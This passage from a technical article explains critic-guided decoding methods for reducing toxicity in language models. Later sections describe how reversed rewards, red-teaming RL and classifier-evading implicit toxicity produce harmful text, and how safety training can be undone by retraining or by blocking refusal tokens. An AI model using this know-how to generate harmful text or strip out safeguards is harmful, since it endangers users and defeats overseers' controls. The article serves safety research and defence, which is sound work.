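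They tested this with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and continuations of 20 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity, as scored by Perspective, was 0.211, compared with 0.264 to 0.269 for four methods without a critic. Perplexity was 25.6, the lowest of the five. Of all the texts generated, 6.8% scored as toxic, the same share as for BOLT, the best of the other four. The method therefore produced toxic texts as often as BOLT did, but its worst texts were less toxic. It generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT.

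These figures don't show whether rewriting drafts reduces toxicity more than using a critic, because Kim and colleagues don't report expected maximum toxicity for CriticControl. Rewriting also makes the user wait for several full drafts before seeing the first word, whereas a critic can steer text as the model generates it.

SWAI, the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), replaces the trained guide with a fixed table of token scores, computed from how often each token occurs in toxic and non-toxic text. At each step, it looks up the scores of the model's most probable tokens, which takes almost no compute, and adds the same bonus to the logits of those that score highest for the desired class.

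An and colleagues compared SWAI with GeDi and DExperts on RealToxicityPrompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They tested whether each method could produce its target class of text, which was sometimes toxic, so the results measure control in both directions rather than a reduction in toxicity. SWAI had the highest accuracy (78.3%, against 76.9% for DExperts and 52.6% for GeDi), but DExperts had a higher F1 score than SWAI (0.585 against 0.552).

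Even the narrow lead in accuracy is doubtful, because the methods were apparently tested on different mixes of cases. SWAI's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 35% of its test cases were toxic, while the same calculation gives 50% for the baseline that only prompts the model. A system that never produced toxic text would have been right 65% of the time on SWAI's cases and 50% on the baseline's. SWAI also missed most of the toxic cases, with a recall of 38%.

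A fixed table has another limit, which this test didn't examine. It gives each token the same score in every context, so it can't lower the probability of an inoffensive opening such as "full of" only when the model would finish the sentence with toxic language.

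## Searching and filtering with a critic

Reweighting looks only one token ahead and changes the probabilities at every step, even when the text doesn't need it. Tree search looks further ahead by exploring several continuations before it commits to a token, but this takes much more computation. Two newer methods intervene more selectively than reweighting. One blocks low-value tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, and the other steers only where the language model is uncertain about the next token.

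### How PPO-MCTS chooses a token

PPO produces a critic as a by-product, and developers usually discard it after training. Liu and colleagues' method, PPO-MCTS, keeps the critic and uses it to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which is best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

To choose one token, the algorithm builds a tree in which each node is an unfinished text and each branch adds a token. It runs S simulations, each with four steps.

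The algorithm first selects a node. It starts from the current text and keeps following the branch with the highest score until it reaches a node that it hasn't evaluated yet:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')} \,\right]$$

Here π is the policy after PPO training, s′ is the text with token a added, and N counts visits. Q is the search's current estimate of the reward after token a. The other term is a bonus for tokens with high probability under the policy but few visits, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets its size.

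Next, the algorithm expands the selected node by adding a branch for each of the k most probable next tokens, then evaluates the node with the critic. Some versions of MCTS finish the text at this point to see how it turns out, but Liu and colleagues skip this to save time.

Finally, the algorithm backs up the new estimate along the path to the root. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the updates are

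$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \bar V(s'), \qquad \bar V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}$$

The reward $\hat r$ includes the KL penalty for the token, so the search also pays for departing from the base model.

In the three-token example, every Q starts at 0.75, the value of the half-written sentence. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, a visit count of 1 at the root and the KL penalty ignored, the scores of A, B and C are 1.25, 1.05 and 0.95, so the first simulation goes to A, where the critic returns 0.9. The scores become 1.25, 1.17 and 1.03, and the second simulation passes through A again to a token beyond it. If the critic gives this longer text only 0.6, A's Q drops to 0.6, the scores become 0.89, 1.27 and 1.10, and the third simulation goes to B. Reweighting would have relied on the critic's first value for A, 0.9.

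After S simulations, the algorithm samples the next token from the visit counts at the root:

$$p(a\mid s_t) \propto N(s_t,a)^{1/\tau}$$

A higher temperature τ gives more varied text, while a τ near zero always picks the most visited token.

### Why Q starts from the parent's value

Standard MCTS starts every untried branch at zero. This works poorly with PPO critics, whose values can be in the tens. Suppose the critic gives 28 to the current text and 30 to the text after branch A, the policy gives branch B a probability of 0.3, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 8, the setting that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment. If B starts at 0, its score is only its bonus, $8 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{N}$, which is just 17 after 50 visits to the root. The search never tries B and takes the branch the policy rates most probable. If B starts at 28 and A's average stays near 30, the search reaches B on its fourth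 simulation.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect in a sentiment task where the model had to continue a negative opening positively. With the parent's value as the starting point, 86.7% of the texts were positive and 79% of the two-word sequences were distinct. With zero as the starting point, those figures were 78.8% and 36%. A larger exploration bonus restored the variety, but the share of positive texts never rose above 80%.

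### Results on toxicity

For the toxicity test, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large by PPO with Perspective as the reward, then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. With ordinary sampling, the average maximum toxicity was 0.188. Generating 20 texts and keeping the best lowered it to 0.178, and PPO-MCTS with 20 simulations per token lowered it to 0.124. Automatic measures of fluency and variety did not get worse.

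The best-of-20 baseline is weaker than it could have been because it used the critic to choose among the samples. PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward of a finished text, so a reward model is the more natural choice for ranking the samples. On sentiment, selecting with the critic left success at about 51%, no better than plain sampling. Selecting with the reward model raised it to 72%, still well below the 87% of PPO-MCTS. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for toxicity.

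Human raters saw a smaller difference. In 200 comparisons, they judged the PPO-MCTS text less toxic 27% of the time and the plain PPO text less toxic 19% of the time, so more than half were ties. If each comparison counts once, PPO-MCTS won 54 to 38, and two equally toxic methods would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. As in the tests of Quark, the raters judged single texts while the automatic figure uses the most toxic of 25, and a policy already trained against toxicity rarely produces a toxic text.

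### The cost of search, and cheaper alternatives

Each of the S simulations per token runs the policy once and the critic once, so PPO-MCTS takes about 2S times as long as ordinary sampling if the two networks are the same size. With 20 simulations per token, a 20-token continuation needs 800 network passes instead of 20. Keeping the part of the tree below the chosen token can save some of these passes, but the estimate leaves out the base model, which the search needs for the KL penalty. Developers can drop the penalty, but Liu and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for the search to exploit errors in the reward.

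Best-of-20 needs about the same amount of computation, but a computer can write 20 drafts in parallel, whereas each simulation depends on the results of the earlier ones. More simulations also bring diminishing returns. On sentiment, 10 simulations gave 79.0% success, 20 gave 82.9% and 50 gave 86.7%, while fluency gradually declined.

Longer training is another alternative, since it requires extra compute only once. Liu and colleagues' PPO policy for positive sentiment had trained for 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, it reached 86.3% without search, practically the same as the 100-step policy with 50 simulations, though its text was less fluent (perplexity 4.12 against 3.42). Combining longer training with search worked better still, and a policy trained for 500 steps reached 96.2% with search.

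Two further comparisons, also on sentiment, tested which parts of the method matter:

| Decoding method | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Critic, one token at a time | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The critic did better than the reward model, as expected from how each learns. The evidence that tree search beats token-by-token choice is weaker than the table suggests, because tree search used 50 simulations and 50 candidates while the token-by-token method considered 10 candidates. With 10 simulations, 10 candidates and the same final temperature, tree search scored between 67% and 84%, depending on another setting. The token-by-token method also sampled from its 10 candidates using only the critic's scores. The exponential rule keeps the policy's probabilities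 as well, and leaving them out probably explains the token-by-token method's poor fluency. Nobody has yet shown that tree search reduces toxicity more than a well-tuned exponential rule with the same critic.

In a chatbot test on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the average reward rose only from 1.718 to 1.753 with the critic. It fell slightly, to 1.700, when the reward model guided the search.

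A simpler search than MCTS may be enough. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared MCTS with value-guided beam search, which keeps a few partial texts at a time and extends those with the best weighted sum of probability and value. They tested both on translation and on toxicity, using GPT-2 and RealToxicityPrompts. Beam search mostly gave better results with far less computation. When the value estimates were accurate, it found almost perfect outputs, while MCTS levelled off below that. They used a policy without PPO training and a toxicity classifier instead of a critic, so the result may not hold for the policy and critic that PPO produces.

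### Forbidding tokens with a low value

A method can also intervene less often. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, start from the observation that most answers are already safe, and that changing a safe answer can only damage its other qualities, such as style or usefulness. Their method forbids every token whose value lies below a threshold c and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest:

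$$\pi_c(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{1}\{V(s') \ge c\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{1}\{V(s') \ge c\}$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 removes C, whose value is 0.3. The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.375. If the base model then finishes the sentence alone, the chance of a non-toxic ending is

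$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

Among all rules that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one stays closest to the base model. For any such rule q,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_c) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when q equals $\pi_c$. The remaining cost is log(1/0.8), or 0.22.

The exponential rule at λ = 5 reaches a slightly higher 0.87 at a lower cost of 0.19, so the filter has no advantage at this step. However, the filter keeps B's odds against A at three to five, and it changes nothing when all the candidates have values above c, whereas the exponential rule shifts probability whenever the values differ.

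With an exact critic, filtering can't make the output less safe, because removing the lowest values from an average never lowers it. Einbinder and colleagues apply this reasoning from the last token back to the first. The search also can't run out of permitted tokens partway through if the prompt's value is at least c. The value of a text is the average of the values one token later, so at least one next token must have a value at least as high.

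As under CriticControl's ratio rule, an exact critic would in fact stop every unsafe text, here because the filter would forbid its last token.

### A limit on needless interventions

A safe text can still look risky halfway through. If its value dips below c at any point, the filter alters it needlessly. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this happens:

$$P(\text{value ever below } c \mid \text{safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\,\Big|\,\text{safe}\right]$$

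where p(x) is the share of the base model's answers to prompt x that are safe. If every prompt is safe 90% of the time and c is 0.2, the limit is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.25 \times 0.111 \approx 2.8\%$$

The proof uses the odds that the text will turn out unsafe, (1 − V)/V. These start at 1 to 9 and must rise to 4 to 1, a 36-fold increase, for the value to fall to 0.2. Among texts that end safely, the expected odds after the next token always equal the current odds. By Ville's inequality, any non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 36 chance, or 2.8%, of ever growing 36-fold.

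The limit is loose for risky prompts. If the base model is safe only half the time, a filter with the same threshold could alter up to 25% of the safe texts. In the three-token example, with a starting value of 0.75 and c at 0.5, the limit is 33%. The filter alters only 8% of the safe texts at this step, because those that begin with C make up 0.06 of the 0.75.

All this assumes that V is the true probability of a safe ending, but a trained critic only estimates it. Even small random errors matter, because a single false drop below c is enough to change the outcome. If a critic's estimate wrongly fell below c at 1% of tokens, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 87% of 200-token answers. The critics that Einbinder and colleagues trained ranked safe and unsafe answers well, but their predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20 on average.

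The remedy is to set the threshold from data, using a statistical method called conformal risk control. The developer lets the base model answer fresh prompts, keeps the n answers that are safe, and records the lowest value that the critic gives at any point in each one. The filter would have altered an answer exactly when this minimum is below c. To alter at most a share α of safe answers, the developer picks the highest c for which

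$$\#\{\text{safe answers with minimum} < c\} \;\le\; \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha \rfloor - 1$$

With 999 safe answers and α at 5%, at most 49 may have a minimum below the threshold c, so c is the fiftieth-lowest minimum.

This guarantee holds for any critic, but a poor one gives low values to many safe answers, which forces the threshold down and lets more harmful text through. In the tests, the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen α. The guarantee requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, so a change in what users ask could break it.

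### How much safer the answers became

Einbinder and colleagues used a small network as their critic. After each token, it predicts from the language model's internal state whether the finished answer will be safe. The decoder draws one token and keeps it if its value reaches the threshold c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. A token that passes at the first attempt adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute that internal state anyway to continue the text.

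In their main experiments, Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ordinary decoding and with three other steering methods that used the same critic. The table comes from a smaller test of the effect of noise in the critic, which compared the filter only with Controlled Decoding, the method that applies the exponential rule. It shows the share of answers that a Llama 3.1 8B judge found harmless before any noise was added. The same judge had also labelled the critic's training data.

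| Prompts | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Filter | α for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 65% |

The standard errors are about 0.02, so only the lead on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance. On that dataset, the filter was allowed to alter 85% of safe answers, so it lost most of the selectivity that motivates the method. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the study. In the three-token example, that strength would lower C's probability only from 0.20 to 0.18. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to hold both methods to a similar average value, as one of their theorems requires, so the table doesn't show which method can make a model safer.

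Their main experiments, which tested every steering method at a range of settings, are more informative. At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed much closer to the base model's than any rival method's did. On two datasets the filter was as helpful as its rivals or slightly more so, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The choice of α makes a large difference, as the figures for HH-RLHF show:

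| α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 0.94 | 0.45 | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 0.96 | 0.43 | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 13% | 45 |

When the filter could alter at most 5% of the safe answers, the strictest limit, answers on HH-RLHF were no safer than the base model's, which scored 0.84, and there was almost no gain on BeaverTails. Useful gains on HH-RLHF began when the limit was 25%. Part of the loss in helpfulness is unavoidable, because the judge is instructed to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful.

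The method is fast compared with tree search. Even at its most aggressive setting, it ran about two-thirds as fast as at its mildest. But it can make individual answers worse. In one published example, a user asked how to make a petrol bomb. The base model declined, but the filtered version rejected a token in the refusal and began to describe the device instead. An exact critic would have prevented this.

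### Steering only where the model is unsure

Filtering still has to check every token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use the critic only at some tokens and let the base model choose the others alone. Their usual criterion is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s_t)\,\log \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s_t)$$

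The decoder applies the exponential rule if the entropy exceeds a threshold and otherwise samples as usual. The best threshold was typically about 1.0. At that threshold, the decoder would steer when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.03 with natural logarithms, but not when they are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, which have an entropy of 0.15.

Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of choosing which tokens to steer. They tried random tokens, the first tokens of the answer, sudden jumps in entropy, and tokens at which the model's attention reached far back into the text. Entropy worked best overall. Steering only the opening tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the decoder steered few tokens, which fits the idea that the first words often determine whether a model refuses. But the gains soon levelled off as the decoder steered more tokens, and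 this method did worse on ordinary requests.

The harmlessness tests used HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, so they covered harmful content beyond toxicity. Across nearly all models and tasks, steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens worked best. Steering more did not help further and sometimes reduced quality. Harmful requests needed a larger share of tokens steered than ordinary ones, because they made the model less certain, so more tokens passed the threshold.

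Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. Comparing longer passages, with eight candidates, took two to four times as much computation as this sparse steering to reach the same quality. Hu and colleagues also found that small critics could guide larger models. For example, a 4-billion-parameter critic could guide a 14-billion-parameter model.

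If the critic is as large as the model and scores ten candidates per token, steering every token takes about 11 times the computation of ordinary generation. Steering only a fifth of the tokens reduces this to about 4 times, if the critic still has to process the tokens it doesn't score.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, not how dangerous the next token is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some confident choices also have large consequences. This could matter especially for toxicity, because a stock phrase that ends in an insult may leave the model almost certain of the next word. The decoder would then leave the insult in place, unless it had already steered away from the phrase. Hu and colleagues did not test their method on such prompts.

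### How accurate the critic must be

Josifoski and colleagues varied the quality of the value estimates. For toxicity, they saved copies of a classifier at intervals during training, from nearly random to fully trained. For translation, they computed a perfect score from the correct answer and mixed in a steadily increasing proportion of the score for a random wrong answer.

With useless estimates, value-guided decoding did no worse than ordinary beam search, because tuning on a small set of examples before each test had selected settings that ignored the estimates. Once the estimates carried some information, the guided methods soon did better than beam search. A noisy critic can therefore still help, but the protection against a useless one depends on tuning with a trustworthy measure of toxicity, which a trained classifier provided in this experiment. If the classifier misses polite prejudice,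 a developer could tune carefully and still not notice that the critic misses it too.

Under the exponential rule, every error in the critic's values changes the token probabilities, and a large λ magnifies the change. Suppose the critic gives A 0.8 and B 0.9, the reverse of their true values. At λ = 10, A's probability falls from 0.82 to 0.38. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 is unaffected, since it still permits A and B and forbids C. With a threshold of 0.85, the same error would make the filter forbid A and permit B. Filtering is more robust than the exponential rule only when few tokens have values near the threshold.

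Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with Controlled Decoding after adding random noise to the critic at every step, up to twice the normal variation of its values within an answer. The filter had a higher harmlessness rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, including the three without noise. At the highest noise level, its rate was 0.945 on HH-RLHF, 0.875 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.895 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.890, 0.795 and 0.870 for Controlled Decoding.

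That is good evidence that the filter still works with a noisy critic, but weaker evidence that noise harms it less. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 percentage points between no noise and the most noise, while Controlled Decoding lost none. A method at its weakest setting hardly uses the critic, so a worse critic has little effect on it. The test also measured only harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether noise led the filter to alter more safe answers, which is the error the method is meant to limit.

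The way a critic learns matters as well. The usual training pushes the prediction at every token towards the reward of the one finished text in which it occurred. This is right on average, but a long opening rarely occurs twice, so the network sees only one outcome for each and tends to predict nearly the same value throughout an answer. Hu and colleagues instead require only that the average of the predictions match the reward:

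$$L = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\phi(s_t) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

Individual predictions can then differ, and in the paper's tests the network gave lower values to passages deliberately made worse. But the loss doesn't force each prediction to equal the expected reward, so the predictions are useful for guiding decoding but aren't strictly estimates of the value function.

The two kinds of training were compared on 100 harmful requests, with every token steered. A separate reward model scored the answers (higher is better). ARGS, an earlier method, applies an ordinary reward model directly to the unfinished text.

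| Source of the guidance | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.5 | −21.2 |
| Reward model on unfinished text (ARGS) | −3.5 | −17.3 |
| Critic, usual training | 13.0 | −6.4 |
| Critic, average matched to the reward | 16.3 | −3.8 |

Both critics beat the reward model by a wide margin, extending Liu and colleagues' finding on sentiment to harmful requests. The change in training added a much smaller gain. ARGS also combines probabilities and scores by a different rule, so the type of network may not explain the whole gap between the critics and the reward model. The reward model used to score the answers belongs to the same series as the one used to train the critics, which may favour the critics. However, a check with GPT-4o on some of the later steering experiments gave the same broad pattern.

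## When the reward favours harmful text

The methods for reducing toxicity work just as well with a reward that favours harmful text, because each one raises the probability of whatever text scores highly. If someone reverses the reward, by accident or on purpose, the same steps will make the model more toxic.

The exponential rule shows this most simply, because reversing the reward means making λ negative. In the three-token example, the values after A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With λ at −2, the weights before normalising are

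$$0.5\,e^{-1.8} = 0.083, \qquad 0.3\,e^{-1.6} = 0.061, \qquad 0.2\,e^{-0.6} = 0.110$$

Dividing each by their sum gives the last row of the table.

| λ | A | B | C | Non-toxic ending | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 0 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

C, the worst token, now has the largest share. The reversed reward lowers the chance of a non-toxic ending by 0.13, while the original reward raised it by only 0.07 at the same strength. The effect is larger because C is far worse than the average and no token is far better. Ordinary text probably also has many acceptable continuations and a few very bad ones, which leaves more room to make a model worse than to make it better.

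The other parts of the pipeline reverse just as easily. If someone swapped the mark on every pair of answers, a reward model with all its scores negated would fit the new data exactly as well as the original fitted the old, since

$$\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l) - (-r(x,y_w))\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A critic trained on the negated reward would learn negated values, so C's advantage would be +0.45 instead of −0.45. Under GRPO, the one toxic answer in a group of four would get an advantage of +1.73 instead of −1.73. In practice, attackers who poison preference data usually reverse only some of the pairs.

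The KL penalty is the only part of training that does not depend on whether the reward favours harmful or harmless text. It keeps the policy close to the base model, which preserves grammar and vocabulary, so a policy trained towards harmful text can remain fluent.

### A sign error at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an accident of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The reward model had learned from labellers who picked the best of four continuations and were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

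According to Ziegler and colleagues, the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. This is puzzling at first, because a reversed penalty would pay the policy for moving away from the base model, and the text would fall apart. They don't write out the arithmetic, but their account makes sense if the bug reversed the total reward, which already contains the penalty, and reversed the penalty inside it as well. Reversing only the total turns the penalty into a bonus. A second reversal inside the brackets turns it back into a penalty:

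$$-\left(r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right) = -r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}, \qquad -\left(r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right) = -r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy always chooses a token that has a probability of one in 100 million under the base model. If the penalty were turned into a bonus, that token would add 0.5 × log(10⁸), or about 9.2, while the reward in the three-token example only ranges from 0 to 1. The policy would choose the least likely tokens and write gibberish. With the penalty intact, the best policy is the one in the last row of the table, which favours C but still writes ordinary language.

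The text became explicit and not merely gloomy because the labelling instructions put explicit material at the bottom of the scale, and the reversed reward trained the policy to produce the lowest-rated text. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Any reward model that recognises harmful text accurately carries this risk, because its accuracy helps reversed training as much as it helps the intended training.

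The team was asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. Automatic checks on fluency or distance from the base model would probably have missed it, since both stayed under control. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. Their suggestion implies that labellers were reading the output during training but had no way to intervene. A toxicity classifier not used in the reward would probably have caught the error too.

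### Agents trained for upvotes

A reward can also favour harmful text because it leaves toxicity out. Alongside their toxicity experiments on Reddit comments, Snell and colleagues used ILQL to train agents to win upvotes. A comment earned a reward of 10 if its votes were positive and 0 if they were negative. One agent learned from the real votes and another from the predictions of a model trained on votes.

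Both agents then averaged −5.00 on the toxicity scale, the score for a moderately toxic reply, compared with −3.51 for the model trained on all the comments. The reported error is 0.00, so practically every reply must have scored exactly −5, because scores for a mixture of harmless and highly toxic replies would have varied. These details don't support the conclusion that rewarding popularity makes a model abusive.

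This is probably because the agents had almost stopped varying their replies. At its best setting, the agent trained on real votes had an entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 1.2 equally likely replies. The other agent's entropy was below 1 nat at every setting that earned the full reward. Each agent was probably giving nearly the same reply to every post, and the toxicity filter happened to mark that reply as moderately toxic.

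Winning upvotes didn't require toxic replies. The agent trained only to avoid toxicity earned 9.07 out of 10 for predicted upvotes, almost twice as much as the model that imitated all the comments (4.87). But the upvote reward didn't distinguish popular harmless replies from popular toxic ones, so which kind an agent learned to write was a matter of chance. A developer who cares about toxicity has to include it in the reward or set a separate limit on it, as Safe RLHF does.

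### Harmful text made for testing

Some researchers reward harmful text on purpose, to find a model's weaknesses before its users do. This testing is called red teaming, and reinforcement learning can automate it.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. They generated questions in several ways, including reinforcement learning, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Because the reward depends on the chatbot's reply, the questions themselves can be polite, and the method can find prompts that a list of offensive words would not catch.

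In 2023, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a language model produce implicit toxicity, meaning text that is hostile without containing offensive words. This text got past several widely used toxicity classifiers, but they detected it better after further training on the examples. This helps defenders because any policy trained against a classifier may end up exploiting the same blind spots, even if nobody intends it.

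In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted a broader collection of harmful text. They argue that safety tests need more varied examples, and that searching for individual prompts that defeat a model yields repetitive ones. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then uses an AI judge's preferences for reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues reversed the principles to describe four kinds of harm: incitement to crime, prejudice, encouragement of dangerous behaviour, and deception.

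The policy over-optimized when trained on this reward. It kept returning to a few themes that the reward model scored highly, and it answered a request about one crime with text about another. The chatbot that learned to say "I'm not sure what you're talking about" also over-optimized, but its reward favoured harmless text. Fang and colleagues propose limiting how confident the reward model can become about any single comparison. This keeps the scores closer together, so the policy gains less by repeating a high-scoring theme.

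An AI judge rated the results from 1 to 5. With the limit, coherence rose from 2.82 to 3.24, and a separate measure of diversity rose from 3.83 to 5.46. Fang and colleagues also report a combined score that gives toxicity a weight of 0.7 and coherence 0.3, and it rose from 2.81 to 3.00. From these figures one can work out the average toxicity:

$$\frac{2.81 - 0.3 \times 2.82}{0.7} \approx 2.8, \qquad \frac{3.00 - 0.3 \times 3.24}{0.7} \approx 2.9$$

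The limit reportedly made the text more coherent without making it less toxic. The toxicity was only around the middle of the scale.

"Coherence" here means how consistently an answer fulfils the harmful request, so a clear, grammatical refusal can get a low score. The original Llama 3 model scored lower on coherence than the policy whose answers drifted off topic. The judge that scored coherence also ranked the answers used to train the reward model, so it is a poor independent check, although a small group of experts reviewed some of the examples.

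This work has so far helped defenders less than the work on implicit toxicity has. Fang and colleagues didn't systematically test whether training on their examples makes a model safer. They report only that adding the examples to safety training did not destabilise it in preliminary experiments. They also withheld the large datasets to prevent misuse.

More usefully, Fang and colleagues conclude that safety training often suppresses harmful knowledge without erasing it. Apart from the requests, the harmful text came from the model they started with, which revised its own answers step by step, so it must already have been able to write such text.

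### Why safety training can be undone

If safety training only suppresses harmful behaviour, later training can bring it back, and anyone able to retrain the model could do this with a reward that favours harmful text.

The KL penalty gives one reason to expect this. The best policy under the penalty, $\pi^*$, multiplies the base model's probabilities by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. A second round of training that started from this policy and used the opposite reward would multiply by the inverse factor, and the two would cancel:

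$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

In the three-token example, steering at λ = 2 lowers C's probability from 0.20 to 0.07, and applying λ = −2 to the new probabilities restores it to 0.20. A finite reward can't reduce any token's probability to zero, so some probability always remains for later training to amplify. Real training never reaches the ideal policy the formula describes, and an algorithm that learns from samples can only reinforce harmful text that the model writes. But in the formula, the penalty that protects fluency also preserves the old behaviour.

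Research on models' internal workings also suggests that training can suppress toxic output without removing the ability to produce it. In 2024, Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic and found that the components that promoted toxic words were still there. Training had made many small changes that led the model's activations to bypass those components, and Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic behaviour back. They studied one small model and one training method, so larger models may differ.

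Earlier work traced refusal to something simpler, a single direction in a model's internal activations, found by comparing the activations for harmful requests with those for harmless ones. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work. When Li and colleagues added the direction to the activations throughout a text, the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. Since one simple change can trigger refusal so completely, the behaviour is unlikely to be spread across everything the model has learned.

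Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the same concentration in the output. They gave harmful questions to an instruction-tuned model and compared its probabilities with those of the base version at each position in its answers. A token's score is the average difference:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s_t)\,\right]$$

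The ten highest-scoring tokens included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", ordinary words that make up most refusals. Wang and colleagues then raised or blocked the top 50 tokens while a model answered harmful requests, and did the same with 50 random tokens for comparison. The table shows how often the model gave an unsafe answer.

| Intervention | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
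| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise their probability | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block them | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Making the safety tokens more likely almost eliminated unsafe answers. But the change multiplied each token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 150, which could make a model refuse almost anything, and Wang and colleagues report no test on harmless requests. Blocking the tokens increased the share of unsafe answers by only 8 percentage points. The increase should have been much larger if safety depended entirely on these tokens.

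The test may also have used the wrong model for that question. Wang and colleagues call the model Qwen2.5 7B, the name they use elsewhere for the base version. They report that the instruction-tuned version gave unsafe answers to only 3% of requests on the same benchmark, compared with 33.5% at the start of this test. If they did use the base version, the experiment shows that a few tokens are enough to trigger a refusal, but it gives little evidence of how far a safety-trained model depends on them.

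Li and colleagues provide a second test, in which they added safety. They restricted training to the probabilities of 50 tokens and used only 100 harmful requests. On seven safety benchmarks, the average rate of unsafe answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on general tests hardly changed (68.9 before, 69.2 after). For Llama 3 8B, the rate of unsafe answers fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. They trained the Llama models with a tenth of the learning rate they used for Qwen, which may explain some of this gap. Safety may also be less concentrated in some models than in others.

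The evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that safety depends on a few dozen tokens is weaker, though the idea has already led to a practical defence.

### Protecting safety during later training

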